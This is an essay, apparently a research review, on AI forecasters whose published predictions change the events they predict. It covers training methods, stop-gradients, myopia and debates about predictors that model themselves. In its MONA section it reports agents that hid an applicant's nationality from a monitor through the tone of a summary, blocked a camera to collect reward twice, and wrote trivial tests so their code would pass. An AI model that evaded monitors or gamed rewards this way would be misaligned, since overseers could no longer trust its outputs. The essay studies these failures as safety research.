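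Whether such a test rewards influence depends on how the company runs it. If one version publishes 0.9 in some towns and the other publishes 1 in others, each version is scored on bank runs it helped to cause, and the version that publishes 1 wins. If both versions instead make a forecast for the same bank and the newspaper publishes only one of them, p, both are scored on the same outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the version closer to f(p) then has the lower expected loss. When the newspaper publishes 1, the probability of a run is 0.946, so the unpublished forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.053, against 0.054 for the published forecast. The forecast of 0.9 also has the lower expected loss when the newspaper publishes it.

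Testing on shared outcomes therefore keeps the influence term out, but it favors forecasts that resemble the published one. If the newspaper publishes 0.1, a rival version that predicts 0.9 scores badly, even though it would be equally accurate if published. Repeating this test works like retraining with a limited set of candidate forecasts.

### How developers train language-model forecasters

Most of the recent published work on training language models to forecast uses questions about events that have already been resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, with news articles from before each prediction date. Its bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, were simulated, so they couldn't move prices. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated training questions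 from daily news. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model to search for its own evidence, and filtered out material published after each question's cutoff. Two environments, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *FutureSim* (2026), replay past news so that a model can forecast as if the date were earlier.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, with forecasts as of several dates before each resolution. They chose checkpoints and hyperparameters using separate resolved events. No forecast made during this training could affect an outcome, so neither the reinforcement learning nor the selection could reward influence.

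A model's forecasts can still affect later training data. If a popular model publishes forecasts this year and its successor trains on this year's events, the successor may learn a forecast that came true because it was published. But training doesn't reward the successor for changing those events, because they are already over.

Influence can return to the training signal more easily in live training. *FutureWorld* (2026) asks a model about events that haven't happened yet, waits for the outcomes and then calculates the rewards. A forecast could change an outcome if someone able to affect the event saw the forecast in time. Reinforcement learning might then restore the influence term, as policy gradients do for the newspaper.

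How much it restores depends on the way the program compares forecasts. Several of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, a model makes four forecasts of each event, and the program scores all four after the event resolves. This comparison works like the newspaper's test with one published forecast. Even if publication changed the event, all four forecasts would be scored on the same outcome, so subtracting the average would largely cancel the influence. A developer would lose this protection by showing each sampled forecast to a different audience and scoring it on that audience's outcome.

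Reinforcement learning can also produce extreme forecasts for reasons unrelated to influence, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that a forecaster has learned to steer outcomes. The usual form of GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that this division can shift the probability a forecaster learns to report. Suppose an event has a fixed probability of 0.7 and a large group of forecasts lies close to 0.7. Under the quadratic rule, the scores vary less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the division gives more weight to cases where it happens. Training then pushes the forecasts toward about 0.845, and that target rises as the forecasts do. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the average but leave out the division.

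### Answers that make later questions easier

A forecast can also reduce a predictor's total loss by making a different event easier to predict. Suppose that on Monday a newspaper forecasts an event whose probability is fixed at 0.5. If it publishes 0.8 instead of 0.5, its expected loss on that event rises by 0.09, but officials react in a way that makes an unrelated event on Tuesday certain rather than 50% likely. This lowers the expected loss on Tuesday's forecast by 0.25.

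Ordinary training doesn't count this reduction in loss, because it treats Tuesday's outcome as a constant. Training that uses the total score for both days as the reward does count it, and so does choosing models by their average loss over the week. Krueger and colleagues' first test has the same structure. Context swapping is more useful here because the benefit arrives later.

*AlphaBet* leaves credit across forecast dates to future work. In one version, the model keeps a notebook between dates, but each forecast is rewarded only for its own score. On resolved events, credit across dates could teach a model to keep better notes, but it couldn't reward changing the event. If a developer used the same method on live, public forecasts, it could also reward changing the event.

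These tests examine learning algorithms and are harder to apply to a finished language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes either describing the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt or fine-tuning the model on it with rewards for the current round only. Cooperation in response to a prompt would be hard to interpret because the model might be imitating cooperative people in its training data. According to the proposal, cooperation after fine-tuning would be more worrying because the rewards would have favored defection throughout. But a capable model might recognize the test, which is probably in its training data, and defect for that reason.

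## Why the same training allows several kinds of predictor

A stop-gradient determines which changes to a model's parameters training reinforces, but not what computation those parameters carry out. Even if a developer ensures that selection never rewards influence on outcomes, several different procedures can produce the forecasts that training favors. Some of these procedures would steer outcomes once people started reading the forecasts.

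The gap is clearest on historical questions, whose outcomes the model can't affect. If an event had probability q and the model forecasts p, the average slope of the quadratic loss with respect to a parameter θ is

2(p − q) × ∂p/∂θ

where ∂p/∂θ is how fast the forecast changes with that parameter. The model's internal workings enter this formula only through ∂p/∂θ. They affect the path that training takes, but once p equals q on every question, the average slope is zero for any procedure, and nothing pushes the model from one procedure to another.

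The stop-gradient makes no difference on these questions, because the influence term is already zero.

### Three procedures with the same training loss

Suppose the newspaper trains its system on old records of the bank, from a time when nobody published forecasts and runs occurred 30% of the time. A consequence-blind procedure estimates how often runs occur and reports that figure. An iterating procedure starts from the same estimate, calculates how readers would respond to it, and repeats the calculation until the forecast and the response match. A score-maximizing procedure calculates the expected loss of every possible forecast, taking into account the forecast's effect on readers, and reports the forecast with the lowest expected loss.

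Nobody read any forecasts in the old records, so all three procedures report 0.3 and have an expected loss of 0.21. They differ once the newspaper starts to publish, assuming that the iterating and score-maximizing procedures have an accurate model of the depositors:

| Procedure | Report on old records | Report once published | Actual probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.188 |
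| Iterates to self-consistency from 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| Picks the best-scoring report | 0.3 | 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The iterating procedure passes through 0.246, 0.195 and 0.155 on its way to 0.1. The consequence-blind procedure ignores its influence and publishes 0.3, which lowers the chance of a run from 30% to 24.6%. Its forecast is therefore wrong by 5.4 percentage points, exactly as much as the score maximizer's. A model can thus be indifferent to its influence without its forecasts being self-consistent.

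If the newspaper keeps training with a stop-gradient after it starts to publish, the new outcomes do separate these reports. The accuracy term is zero at 0.1 but 0.108 at both 0.3 and 1, so training lowers those two forecasts. But training still doesn't distinguish between the kinds of procedure that could produce a report of 0.1.

### Several ways to ignore consequences

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, classifies the procedures that fit historical data equally well by whether the predictor describes the actual world or a counterfactual one, whether it considers each question separately, and which decision theory it follows. Each of these distinctions covers some of the ways a predictor might take its own influence into account. A fully consequence-blind predictor would not take its influence into account in any of these ways.

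A counterfactual predictor describes a world in which its forecast has no effect. Armstrong originally proposed hiding the forecast on a small random share of occasions until the outcome is known, and training only on those occasions. At the bank, this would teach the system to report 0.3 even on days when the newspaper publishes. The method is slow and discards most of the data. It can also fail to remove the forecast's influence, because people may reword a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again, and the published answer to the reworded question can affect the outcome of the original.

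A predictor that describes a counterfactual world can still take the real one into account. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about fiction, but the person may choose an answer to impress friends.

Self-consistent forecasts can also return when there are two counterfactual predictors. Suppose two newspapers each have a system that forecasts as if depositors saw only the other newspaper's forecast. Each system then reports f of the other's forecast. For the bank, the two forecasts can be consistent only if both are 0.1, both are 0.6 or both are 0.9. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the only equilibria are fixed points, which is true for the bank but not for every response function. Two traffic services could settle on opposite forecasts, about 0.02 and 0.98. Each would be correct about what drivers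 would do if they saw only the other service's forecast.

A *myopic* predictor, as the term is used here, considers each question separately. A predictor that isn't myopic may give a worse answer now to get easier questions later, or fewer of them. Suppose a run closes the bank permanently, so nobody asks about it again. If the predictor publishes 0.1 each day, its expected loss is 0.09 per day and the bank lasts ten days on average, so the expected total loss is 0.9. If it publishes 0.9 each day, the expected daily loss is the same, but the bank lasts only 1.1 days on average, so the expected total is 0.1. A predictor that minimized its total loss would therefore publish 0.9.

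A predictor that maximized total points for accuracy would do the opposite and keep the bank open to get more questions. If each question earned 1 minus the loss, publishing 0.1 would earn 9.1 points on average and publishing 0.9 would earn 1.0. On historical records, forecasts don't affect which questions come next, so both predictors would look the same as a myopic one.

A predictor might also try to make its earlier predictions come true. If it had given a 90% chance of a bank run on Friday and was asked another question on Wednesday, it could answer in a way that alarmed depositors and made the run more likely. Training on historical data offers no opportunity to do this, so it can't rule the behavior out either.

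A myopic predictor can still influence the event it is predicting. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia may be close to sufficient for safety, depending on how dangerous it is to optimize for fixed points. If a forecast implies that people will do something that hurts them, they will usually do something else, which makes the forecast wrong. Self-consistent forecasts should therefore tend to look acceptable to those who hear them. The exception is when each person does best by acting on the bad news, as in a bank run or when selling shares before a predicted fall.

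The last axis is decision theory. An acausal predictor considers both what its forecast causes and what the forecast indicates about copies of itself and similar models. This can undo the benefits of myopia. The predictor might accept a worse score today because doing so is evidence that its past and future versions make similar sacrifices, which help its score on today's question. Outcomes in historical data don't depend on what the predictor reports, so a capable acausal predictor would make the same forecasts on that data as a causal one.

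Hudson and Treutlein think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. They think it is at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopia by default, and they hope the same is true of causal reasoning. These are judgments about how networks generalize, and the post contains no experiments to support them.

### The argument from missing reward

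The case that stop-gradient training makes the model itself indifferent has three premises:

1. Training gives no reward for steering.
2. A model doesn't learn what training doesn't reward.
3. A model doesn't do what it hasn't learned to do.

If all three are true, the finished model doesn't steer outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson make this argument cautiously in their work on stop-gradients, saying that a model trained on historical data may never learn to optimize outcomes because doing so has no advantage on that data. They add that a trained model may optimize a different objective when it generalizes to new predictions.

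The forecasting stage may not reward a model for influencing outcomes, but most language-model forecasters have also gone through other training stages. Developers may already have used reinforcement learning to teach the same network to complete tasks or please users, which rewards outputs for their effects. The model could therefore already have a goal when forecasting training begins, and a stop-gradient in that stage can't undo the earlier updates.

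The claim that models don't learn what training doesn't reward has a well-known class of counterexamples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations, even though the developers specified the intended goal correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example from a video game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, but during training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, even though reaching it without the coin had never earned a reward.

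On historical questions, a predictor maximizes its score by reporting honestly. Score maximization is an obvious wrong goal that the predictor could learn instead of honest reporting, because training improves the score.

Honest reporting is simpler than score maximization, which gives some reason to expect training to produce it. Many researchers think that neural network training tends to favor the simpler of the procedures that fit the data. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an honest reporter and a score maximizer both must estimate the probability of each outcome. The score maximizer then needs a further calculation to decide what to report, which is unnecessary in training because a proper score already favors the honest estimate.

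This argument supports honesty better than blindness to the predictor's own influence. An honest predictor that takes its readers into account could publish either 0.1 or 0.9. Unlike a score maximizer, it would not prefer the more predictable outcome, so something else would have to determine which number it publishes.

A model may do something it was never trained to do if it has learned the parts separately. Historical data include many cases in which analysts' forecasts moved markets, so a model can learn how people respond to forecasts even if its own have never affected anyone. If another stage of training has taught it to choose outputs by their results, it may combine the two abilities the first time its own forecasts can affect outcomes.

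Better knowledge can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a more accurate model of the effects of its actions would normally help a planning system in new situations, but a system with the wrong goal will pursue that goal more competently. For example, a score maximizer that assumed depositors would ignore its prediction would publish 0.3, but it would publish 1 if it then learned the true response function.

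### Whether steering costs too much to learn

The best reply in favor of indifference is that a steering procedure uses capacity without lowering the training loss. To choose a forecast by its effects, a network has to represent the forecast as a cause, estimate how readers would respond to many alternatives, and compare the results. On historical questions, it would do all this and end up with the same estimate it started with. The network could use that capacity to lower its loss elsewhere.

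Even a small penalty for the extra machinery that steering requires would then make training favor a consequence-blind procedure. If the penalty were 0.001, a steering procedure would have a total loss of 0.211 on the old bank records, compared with 0.210 for a consequence-blind one, and no gain in accuracy would offset the difference.

This argument seems strong for a small network that learns only to forecast, where the extra machinery would have no other use. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which needs planning and knowledge of human behavior for other tasks and would only have to learn to connect these abilities to the forecast. Reusing an existing tendency to choose outputs by their results might even be simpler than learning a separate procedure for honest reporting.

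Gradient descent also makes small changes to the procedure a model already has, rather than comparing whole procedures and picking the simplest. Suppose a penalty on large weights shrinks an unused weight by 0.001% per step. The weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve, so a short round of forecasting training would barely affect it. Shrinking weights that help a steering procedure arrive at the correct historical forecast would raise the loss.

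A developer can train more strongly against steering by including situations where steering is possible but doesn't improve the predictor's score. Hudson (2025) did this in *Joint Scoring Rules*, using a toy environment and a zero-sum score. Under this score, one predictor can gain only if another loses, so making an outcome easier for everyone to predict gives no predictor an advantage. Training on it improved accuracy and could eliminate manipulative behavior that the predictors had already learned. Learned steering therefore isn't necessarily permanent, although a large model might stop steering only in situations that resemble its training.

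### MONA

The closest experiment comes from reinforcement learning. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents at Google DeepMind by crediting each action only with the reward for its own step, not with any later rewards it led to. The reward for a step can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

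MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires a combination of at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action.

In one environment, a language model was rewarded for writing correct test cases for a programming problem and then for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code did well on these tests but badly on better, held-out ones. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced this behavior.

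In another environment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

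The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole without blocking the camera.

These results support the premise that models don't learn what training doesn't reward. In the two language-model tasks, the agents received the same feedback under both methods, and only the assignment of credit differed. However, one run of the loan experiment is evidence against it. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still didn't mention it and kept hiding it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended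 to avoid the subject before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it explored and learned.

The MONA paper also acknowledges that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. If developers have given a model a lasting character, it may pursue reward hacks that MONA training doesn't encourage. MONA can also make agents less capable, because they don't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee.

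The protection works only if the approval does not depend on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned.

In the original camera project's released results, neural-network agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, none did, and 99.9% of cases showed the intended behavior. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples. His best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once.

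All this is indirect evidence about forecasters, mainly because MONA still gives an agent full credit for its effects within a single step. The newspaper publishes a forecast and receives its score for that forecast in the same step, so a MONA agent in its place would still learn to publish 1. The experiments are more relevant to cases where Monday's forecast makes Tuesday's event easier to predict.

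The agents also had the chance to hack during training and received no credit for it, whereas a model trained on historical questions has no chance to steer outcomes until training is over. In the camera environment, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so it could discourage the agent from blocking the camera. A stop-gradient doesn't discourage steering in this way. The programming task is a closer parallel, because the reward for writing tests ignored how thoroughly they covered the problem.

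Researchers could test this more directly by training forecasters on resolved questions, then showing their forecasts to simulated depositors and checking whether the forecasts were near 0.3, 0.1 or 1. They could repeat the test with models that had first learned to pursue goals in other tasks, to measure how much of that behavior carries over into forecasting.

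## Predictors that model their own output

A predictor can reach a self-consistent forecast, or pick the forecast that scores best, only if it represents its own forecast as an event in the world. It has little reason to do that when asked about settled events. But once people read its forecasts before acting, those forecasts become part of what it has to predict.

### How training teaches a predictor about its influence

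Suppose the newspaper also covers a second bank, whose depositors respond more simply. A run has probability 0.2 + 0.2p on quiet days, when few of them read the paper, and 0.2 + 0.6p on busy days, when many do. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.25 for quiet days and 0.5 for busy days.

If half the days are busy and the predictor ignores readership, stop-gradient training converges to a forecast of 1/3 for every day. Runs then follow 26.7% of the time on quiet days and 40% on busy days. The accuracy term is 0.133 on quiet days and −0.133 on busy days, and these cancel only because the predictor gives the same forecast every day. A network that receives the readership figure as input will lower its quiet-day forecast to 0.25 and raise its busy-day forecast to 0.5. Training rewards the network for taking the readers' response into account because the outcomes already include that response.

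Stop-gradient training still doesn't reward the predictor for influencing the outcome. If the forecast is 0.25 on a quiet day, lowering it slightly would make the bank more predictable and reduce the expected loss, but a stop-gradient leaves the forecast at 0.25.

A network could get this far by learning that runs are more common on busy days, without representing its own forecast. To learn the response function, it needs examples of what follows different forecasts under similar conditions, which the newspaper's archive can supply. If the input shows that the paper published 0.3 on a busy day, the best prediction of a run is 0.38, and the network will learn this in training as it would any other fact about the bank. It must then connect "the newspaper's forecast" with the number it is about to produce.

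### The dualist predictor

In 2019, several people on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued about whether a predictor would make that connection. Abram Demski had written a story about an AI predictor, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a system would probably be a "dualist". It might learn that the world contains a machine called the Predict-O-Matic whose predictions tend to be accurate, but it would treat that machine like any other object. He thought it would need special code to treat the machine as itself. He offered $100 to the first commenter to clearly explain how a dualist predictor might go wrong.

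John_Maxwell argued that ordinary prediction doesn't include checking whether a prediction would remain true after people had read it. His example of this check is a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst notices that his column would make investors sell, so the stock would no longer be overvalued. He drops the column and looks for one that would still be true once published. A predictor also can't use its answer as an input while it is still computing that answer, and a full simulation of itself would contain another simulation, and so on without end.

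Demski replied that a predictor doesn't need to know its exact answer in advance, because it may have become fairly good at guessing what it will say. On a busy day at the second bank, a predictor that guessed it would publish 0.45 would expect a run with probability 0.47. If it then published 0.47, the actual probability would be 0.482. The forecast would miss the actual probability by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the predictor's guess about its own forecast was off by two. But Demski added that if the predictor starts to anticipate its own anticipations, its output may change too quickly for it to learn.

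He also asked what happens if a predictor doesn't look for self-consistent forecasts. It must still publish something, and it may converge to a self-fulfilling forecast anyway or produce inconsistent ones forever, depending on the learning algorithm and the situation. Dualism therefore doesn't prevent the newspaper from reaching a forecast of 0.9 at the first bank, since repeated retraining can take it there without any self-model.

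### Whether simplicity merges the predictor with its self-model

Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, thought that training would remove the dualism. If the data contain enough information about the predictor that it has to model itself, the network holds much of the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of that machinery. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, and machine learning favors simple models.

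John_Maxwell answered that most training data isn't about the model or its training algorithm. He said a program learns about itself only by observation, just as people have to study brains despite having them. He compared the argument to expecting a file-compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger replied that the argument depends on the simplicity of the trained model, not of the dataset. In a system like GPT-2, an early language model, training produces all the prediction machinery, so a duplicate of it would make the model more complex. He agreed that a network may not understand its own weights but said it does understand its predictive process, and the two didn't reach agreement.

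Merging saves more when the self-model is detailed, but the network would build a detailed self-model only if the data required one. If the predictor only has to represent that the newspaper usually publishes about 0.1, a single number is enough, and merging would save almost nothing.

The network's architecture matters too, and Hubinger's conclusion seems more plausible for today's reasoning models than for a network that has to produce its forecast in a single pass through its layers, as many do. To predict how readers will react to its forecast, a single-pass network might need a second copy of its forecasting machinery in its later layers, which would cancel the saving. A reasoning model can write down a draft forecast, read it, and use the same weights to consider how depositors would react.

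Even a predictor that fully identified the newspaper's forecast as its own wouldn't gain a preference between outcomes by doing so. It could still report the outcome it predicted. The identification would matter more if the predictor already had a goal, because its model of the world would then include which object it controlled.

### Whether online training selects fixed-point finders

Lukas Finnveden argued that if the loss comes from what happens after each prediction, training will select against a model that ignores its own influence, regardless of which model is simpler, because its predictions will be bad. Training will instead favor a model that happens to reason correctly about its own behavior and find self-consistent forecasts. He accepted that a model trained on a fixed dataset would probably stay dualist.

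John_Maxwell objected that gradient descent doesn't simulate how a prediction will affect the next outcome, and that Finnveden was really describing reinforcement learning. Finnveden thought a developer might end up doing something close to reinforcement learning by training on live outcomes while believing that this was ordinary supervised learning.

Finnveden's conclusion about the forecasts themselves holds without reinforcement learning, since stop-gradient training on live outcomes can settle only at a self-consistent forecast. But the network may not search for that forecast internally, because it can store the answer if depositors always respond in the same way.

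Internal search becomes useful when readers' response to the forecast keeps changing. Suppose the share of depositors who follow the newspaper at the second bank varies from day to day, so that a forecast of p leads to a run with probability 0.2 + kp, and the network can observe k. The self-consistent forecast is 0.2/(1 − k). A network could learn this formula, or it could start with a forecast of 0.2 and repeatedly replace it with the run probability it would produce. With k = 0.6, five rounds leave 8% of the original error. Stop-gradient training would reward either method, because both are accurate on days the network hasn't seen.

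Finnveden also proposed a thought experiment in which the program randomly changes the model after each prediction, in proportion to the prediction's error. He was fairly confident that this would lead to self-consistent forecasts. It would if a correct prediction had no error, but a probability forecast has an error even when it is exactly right. Suppose that after each outcome at the first bank, the program randomly moves the forecast up or down by a small multiple of its distance from the outcome. The forecast moves less where the expected loss is low, so it stays there longer. In the long run it spends about 1.7 times as long close to 1 as in an equally narrow range around 0.9, although only 0.9 is honest. Trial-and-error learning therefore restores the preference for predictable outcomes that a gradient with fixed outcomes leaves out.

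### Jumping ahead

A predictor might also learn how its own forecasts change over time, as the running app's forecasts did while its user came to rely on it. Demski said that a predictor that partly anticipates such a drift will "jump ahead", so that more of the convergence happens inside its computation and less through events in the world.

On busy days at the second bank, full retraining moves a forecast of 0.3 to 0.38, then 0.428, then 0.457. A predictor that anticipated its next update could skip 0.38 and publish 0.428. If it always looked one update ahead, each round would leave the forecast at 36% of its previous distance from 0.5, instead of 60%.

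Looking one update ahead can increase the error when retraining overshoots. For the traffic service whose drivers do the opposite of what it announces, each full retraining near 0.5 doubles the error and reverses its direction, while looking one update ahead quadruples the error. Demski accordingly expected much weaker guarantees from this haphazard process than from a real search for fixed points.

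At the first bank, a predictor that jumps ahead from 0.3 moves toward 0.1, and one that jumps ahead from 0.61 moves toward 0.9. Each reaches the forecast that retraining would have reached, but sooner, and without comparing 0.1 with 0.9. By contrast, a predictor that explicitly lists all the self-consistent forecasts has to choose one. Demski described this as creating "handles" for optimizing the world, even if the choice is random at first. If some later stage of training rewarded the model for its effects, it would already have a list of futures to choose from.

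### Self-models that confirm themselves

The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, who described an honest predictor that acts as if it had a goal. The predictor models itself only crudely, as a metal box on the desk that makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how hard he tries to protect them, which depends on the probability the box gives. If the probability is low, he will put less effort into protecting the files and will buy more paper, so he will need more paperclips. The predictor therefore predicts that the box will announce the lowest self-fulfilling probability, and it reports that number because the number is by definition correct once announced.

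The predictor reports what it expects to happen and doesn't value paperclips. Its expectations include a theory of its own behavior that is false until its report makes it true. Bunthut's argument is also a reply to the objection that a predictor can't know its answer before giving it. The predictor needs only a simple model of itself, because believing that model makes it behave as simply as the model describes.

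At the first bank, the equivalent self-model is that the newspaper always publishes the highest self-fulfilling figure. The predictor then expects the newspaper to publish 0.9, so it expects a run with probability 0.9 and reports 0.9. Its record confirms both the forecast and the self-model. Because the forecast is self-consistent, the accuracy term is zero, and stop-gradient training does not correct the forecast on average.

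A predictor seems unlikely to acquire such a belief about paperclips, but a few bad years could lead it to believe that the newspaper tends to publish alarming forecasts, which would have the same effect. The opposite belief, that the newspaper's forecasts are usually reassuring, would confirm itself equally well at 0.1. Self-models therefore add another way for a predictor's starting point to decide the outcome. But not every self-model confirms itself. If the predictor believed that the newspaper always publishes 0.4, it would report 0.41, because 0.4 isn't self-consistent, and the belief would turn out false.

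A predictor can reinforce its own predictions even without a self-model. Vanessa Kosoy considered one that samples an outcome, A or B, from its current probabilities and announces it. If it announces B, B always happens. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. The predictor doesn't model its influence and only learns how often each outcome occurs. If it announces B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the probability it assigns to B rises. It eventually announces B almost always. If it fully retrained on exact frequencies after each round, the probability it assigns to A would halve about every 69 rounds.

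Kosoy's result follows from the rule for self-consistent forecasts, though it might look like a reward for influence. If x is the probability that the predictor announces B, the probability that B happens is 0.01 + 0.99x, which equals x only at x = 1. If predictions of A instead came true 90% of the time and predictions of B 99%, with the other outcome happening otherwise, B's share of predictions would settle at 91%. B gets the larger share because predictions of A are more likely to fail, and each failed prediction is evidence for the other outcome. When both predictions always come true, the shares stay where they are. *Predictors as Agents* retracted its argument because of an example of this kind.

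Kosoy also raised a more speculative danger, that some of the hypotheses a predictor considers might describe intelligent agents with their own goals. Such an agent could predict correctly until the predictor relied on it, then make a prediction meant to cause irreversible change. If that prediction came true, the predictor would rely on the agent even more. This would require a predictor powerful enough to consider such hypotheses in detail.

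### Predictors that believe in other predictors

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell argued that a predictor could search for self-consistent forecasts without recognizing itself. It would only need to assume that some predictor is always right. Suppose system A predicts that an important person will consult system B, which has an excellent record. A writes a story of what will happen and revises it until it is plausible. A story in which B's forecast turns out wrong seems implausible, so A may keep changing the forecast or the events that follow until they agree. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that this wasn't certain, because a revision could make one part of the story more plausible and another part less so.

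He also gave a version that uses *beam search*, which extends many candidate stories at once and discards the less probable ones. If a million candidates each contain a different forecast by B, the search will discard those in which the forecast fails and keep the self-fulfilling ones.

A search for the single most probable story can also favor predictable futures. Suppose a system assigns a 60% chance to answering X, which could lead to 500 equally likely futures, and a 40% chance to answering Y, which leads to only one. Each story with X then has a probability of 0.12%, while the story with Y has 40%. Sampling would produce X more often, but the search returns Y. A developer could therefore train a model with a stop-gradient and still introduce a preference for predictable outcomes through the method that generates its answers.

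As a remedy, John_Maxwell proposes asking for predictions that assume people will ignore them and those of any other very accurate predictor. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) later explored a broader form of this strategy for language models, which they regard as predictive models of the world. Such a model may be predicting another AI system's output without its developers knowing, which they consider a potentially fatal problem. They suggest carefully choosing the conditions in a question so that the model predicts something desirable instead.

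### Predictors with no concept of themselves

Steven Byrnes proposed avoiding self-models by design. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he describes a system whose model of the world doesn't identify anything as the system itself, its parts or its effects. That model might include, from news reports, a research project that uses a certain supercomputer in Mexico. Even if the system were running on that computer, it wouldn't identify the project as itself. A user would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years, then try the treatment described in the answer.

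Byrnes argued that a system with no idea that it exists in the world can't set out to manipulate anyone. If news of the first cure reached the system, it might start to predict what the famous oracle in Mexico would say next. Its answers could then become manipulative if it wrongly believed the oracle was manipulative. He thought such an error would be bizarrely specific but, to be safe, suggested asking about discoveries by people with no access to AI oracles. A later comment by Bunthut shows how such an error could confirm itself.

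The main objection was that nobody knew how to build such a system. One commenter pointed out that a system that affects the world can often predict it better if it accounts for its own influence. The commenter also expected two of Byrnes's three examples, a large language model and an algorithm modeled on the human neocortex, to become self-aware under his definition. Byrnes himself withdrew the third, an ideal computer that searches all possible programs for the one that best predicts its data, because he realized that the winning program might be self-aware. He described the proposal as preliminary brainstorming.

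Another commenter suggested keeping information about the system out of its data, but doubted that this was practical. At a company that sold advertising insights, he had helped remove personal details from customer records to meet European rules, but the company later found it could still narrow a record down to about three people on average. Byrnes preferred to leave the data alone and stop the system from representing its own processing. He compared this to a problem in computer security.

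One objection to the safety claim is that a process can have systematic effects on the world without having a concept of itself. Evolution has no such concept, yet it has produced increasingly efficient ways of evolving and spread them widely. A smaller example is the running app, whose forecasts and user drifted together toward a predictable routine.

In a later post, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes argued that training only on answers that are already settled does not reward a learner for representing the effects of its processing. This argument is more convincing than the claim that a self-unaware system is easy to build, but it applies only to that kind of training. The second bank's network is trained on live outcomes, so it predicts better if it represents how strongly its readers respond.

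### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Byrnes and develops a mathematical theory of agents that predict their own actions. Standard reinforcement learning places the agent outside its environment. In this theory, the agent considers hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and the observations that follow. Averaging over these hypotheses gives the agent a self-model (the probabilities of its actions) and a model of the environment (the probabilities of its observations given its actions).

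Each hypothesis covers both the agent's actions and the rest of the world, so an agent's action can change its beliefs about the rest of the world. For example, an agent may be about to play a prisoner's dilemma against what is probably a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns 45% probability to a universe where both cooperate, 45% to one where both defect, and 10% to one where each tosses a coin to decide. Its initial probability that the other player cooperates is 50%, which it updates to 95% if it cooperates itself and to 5% if it defects. Its expected reward is therefore 2.85 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

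Meulemans and colleagues therefore let their agents reason evidentially. A causal agent would hold the other player's probability of cooperating at 50% and defect, because it would expect a reward of 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. They chose the evidential version partly because today's large AI models estimate conditional probabilities, such as what usually follows a given action, and don't easily represent interventions.

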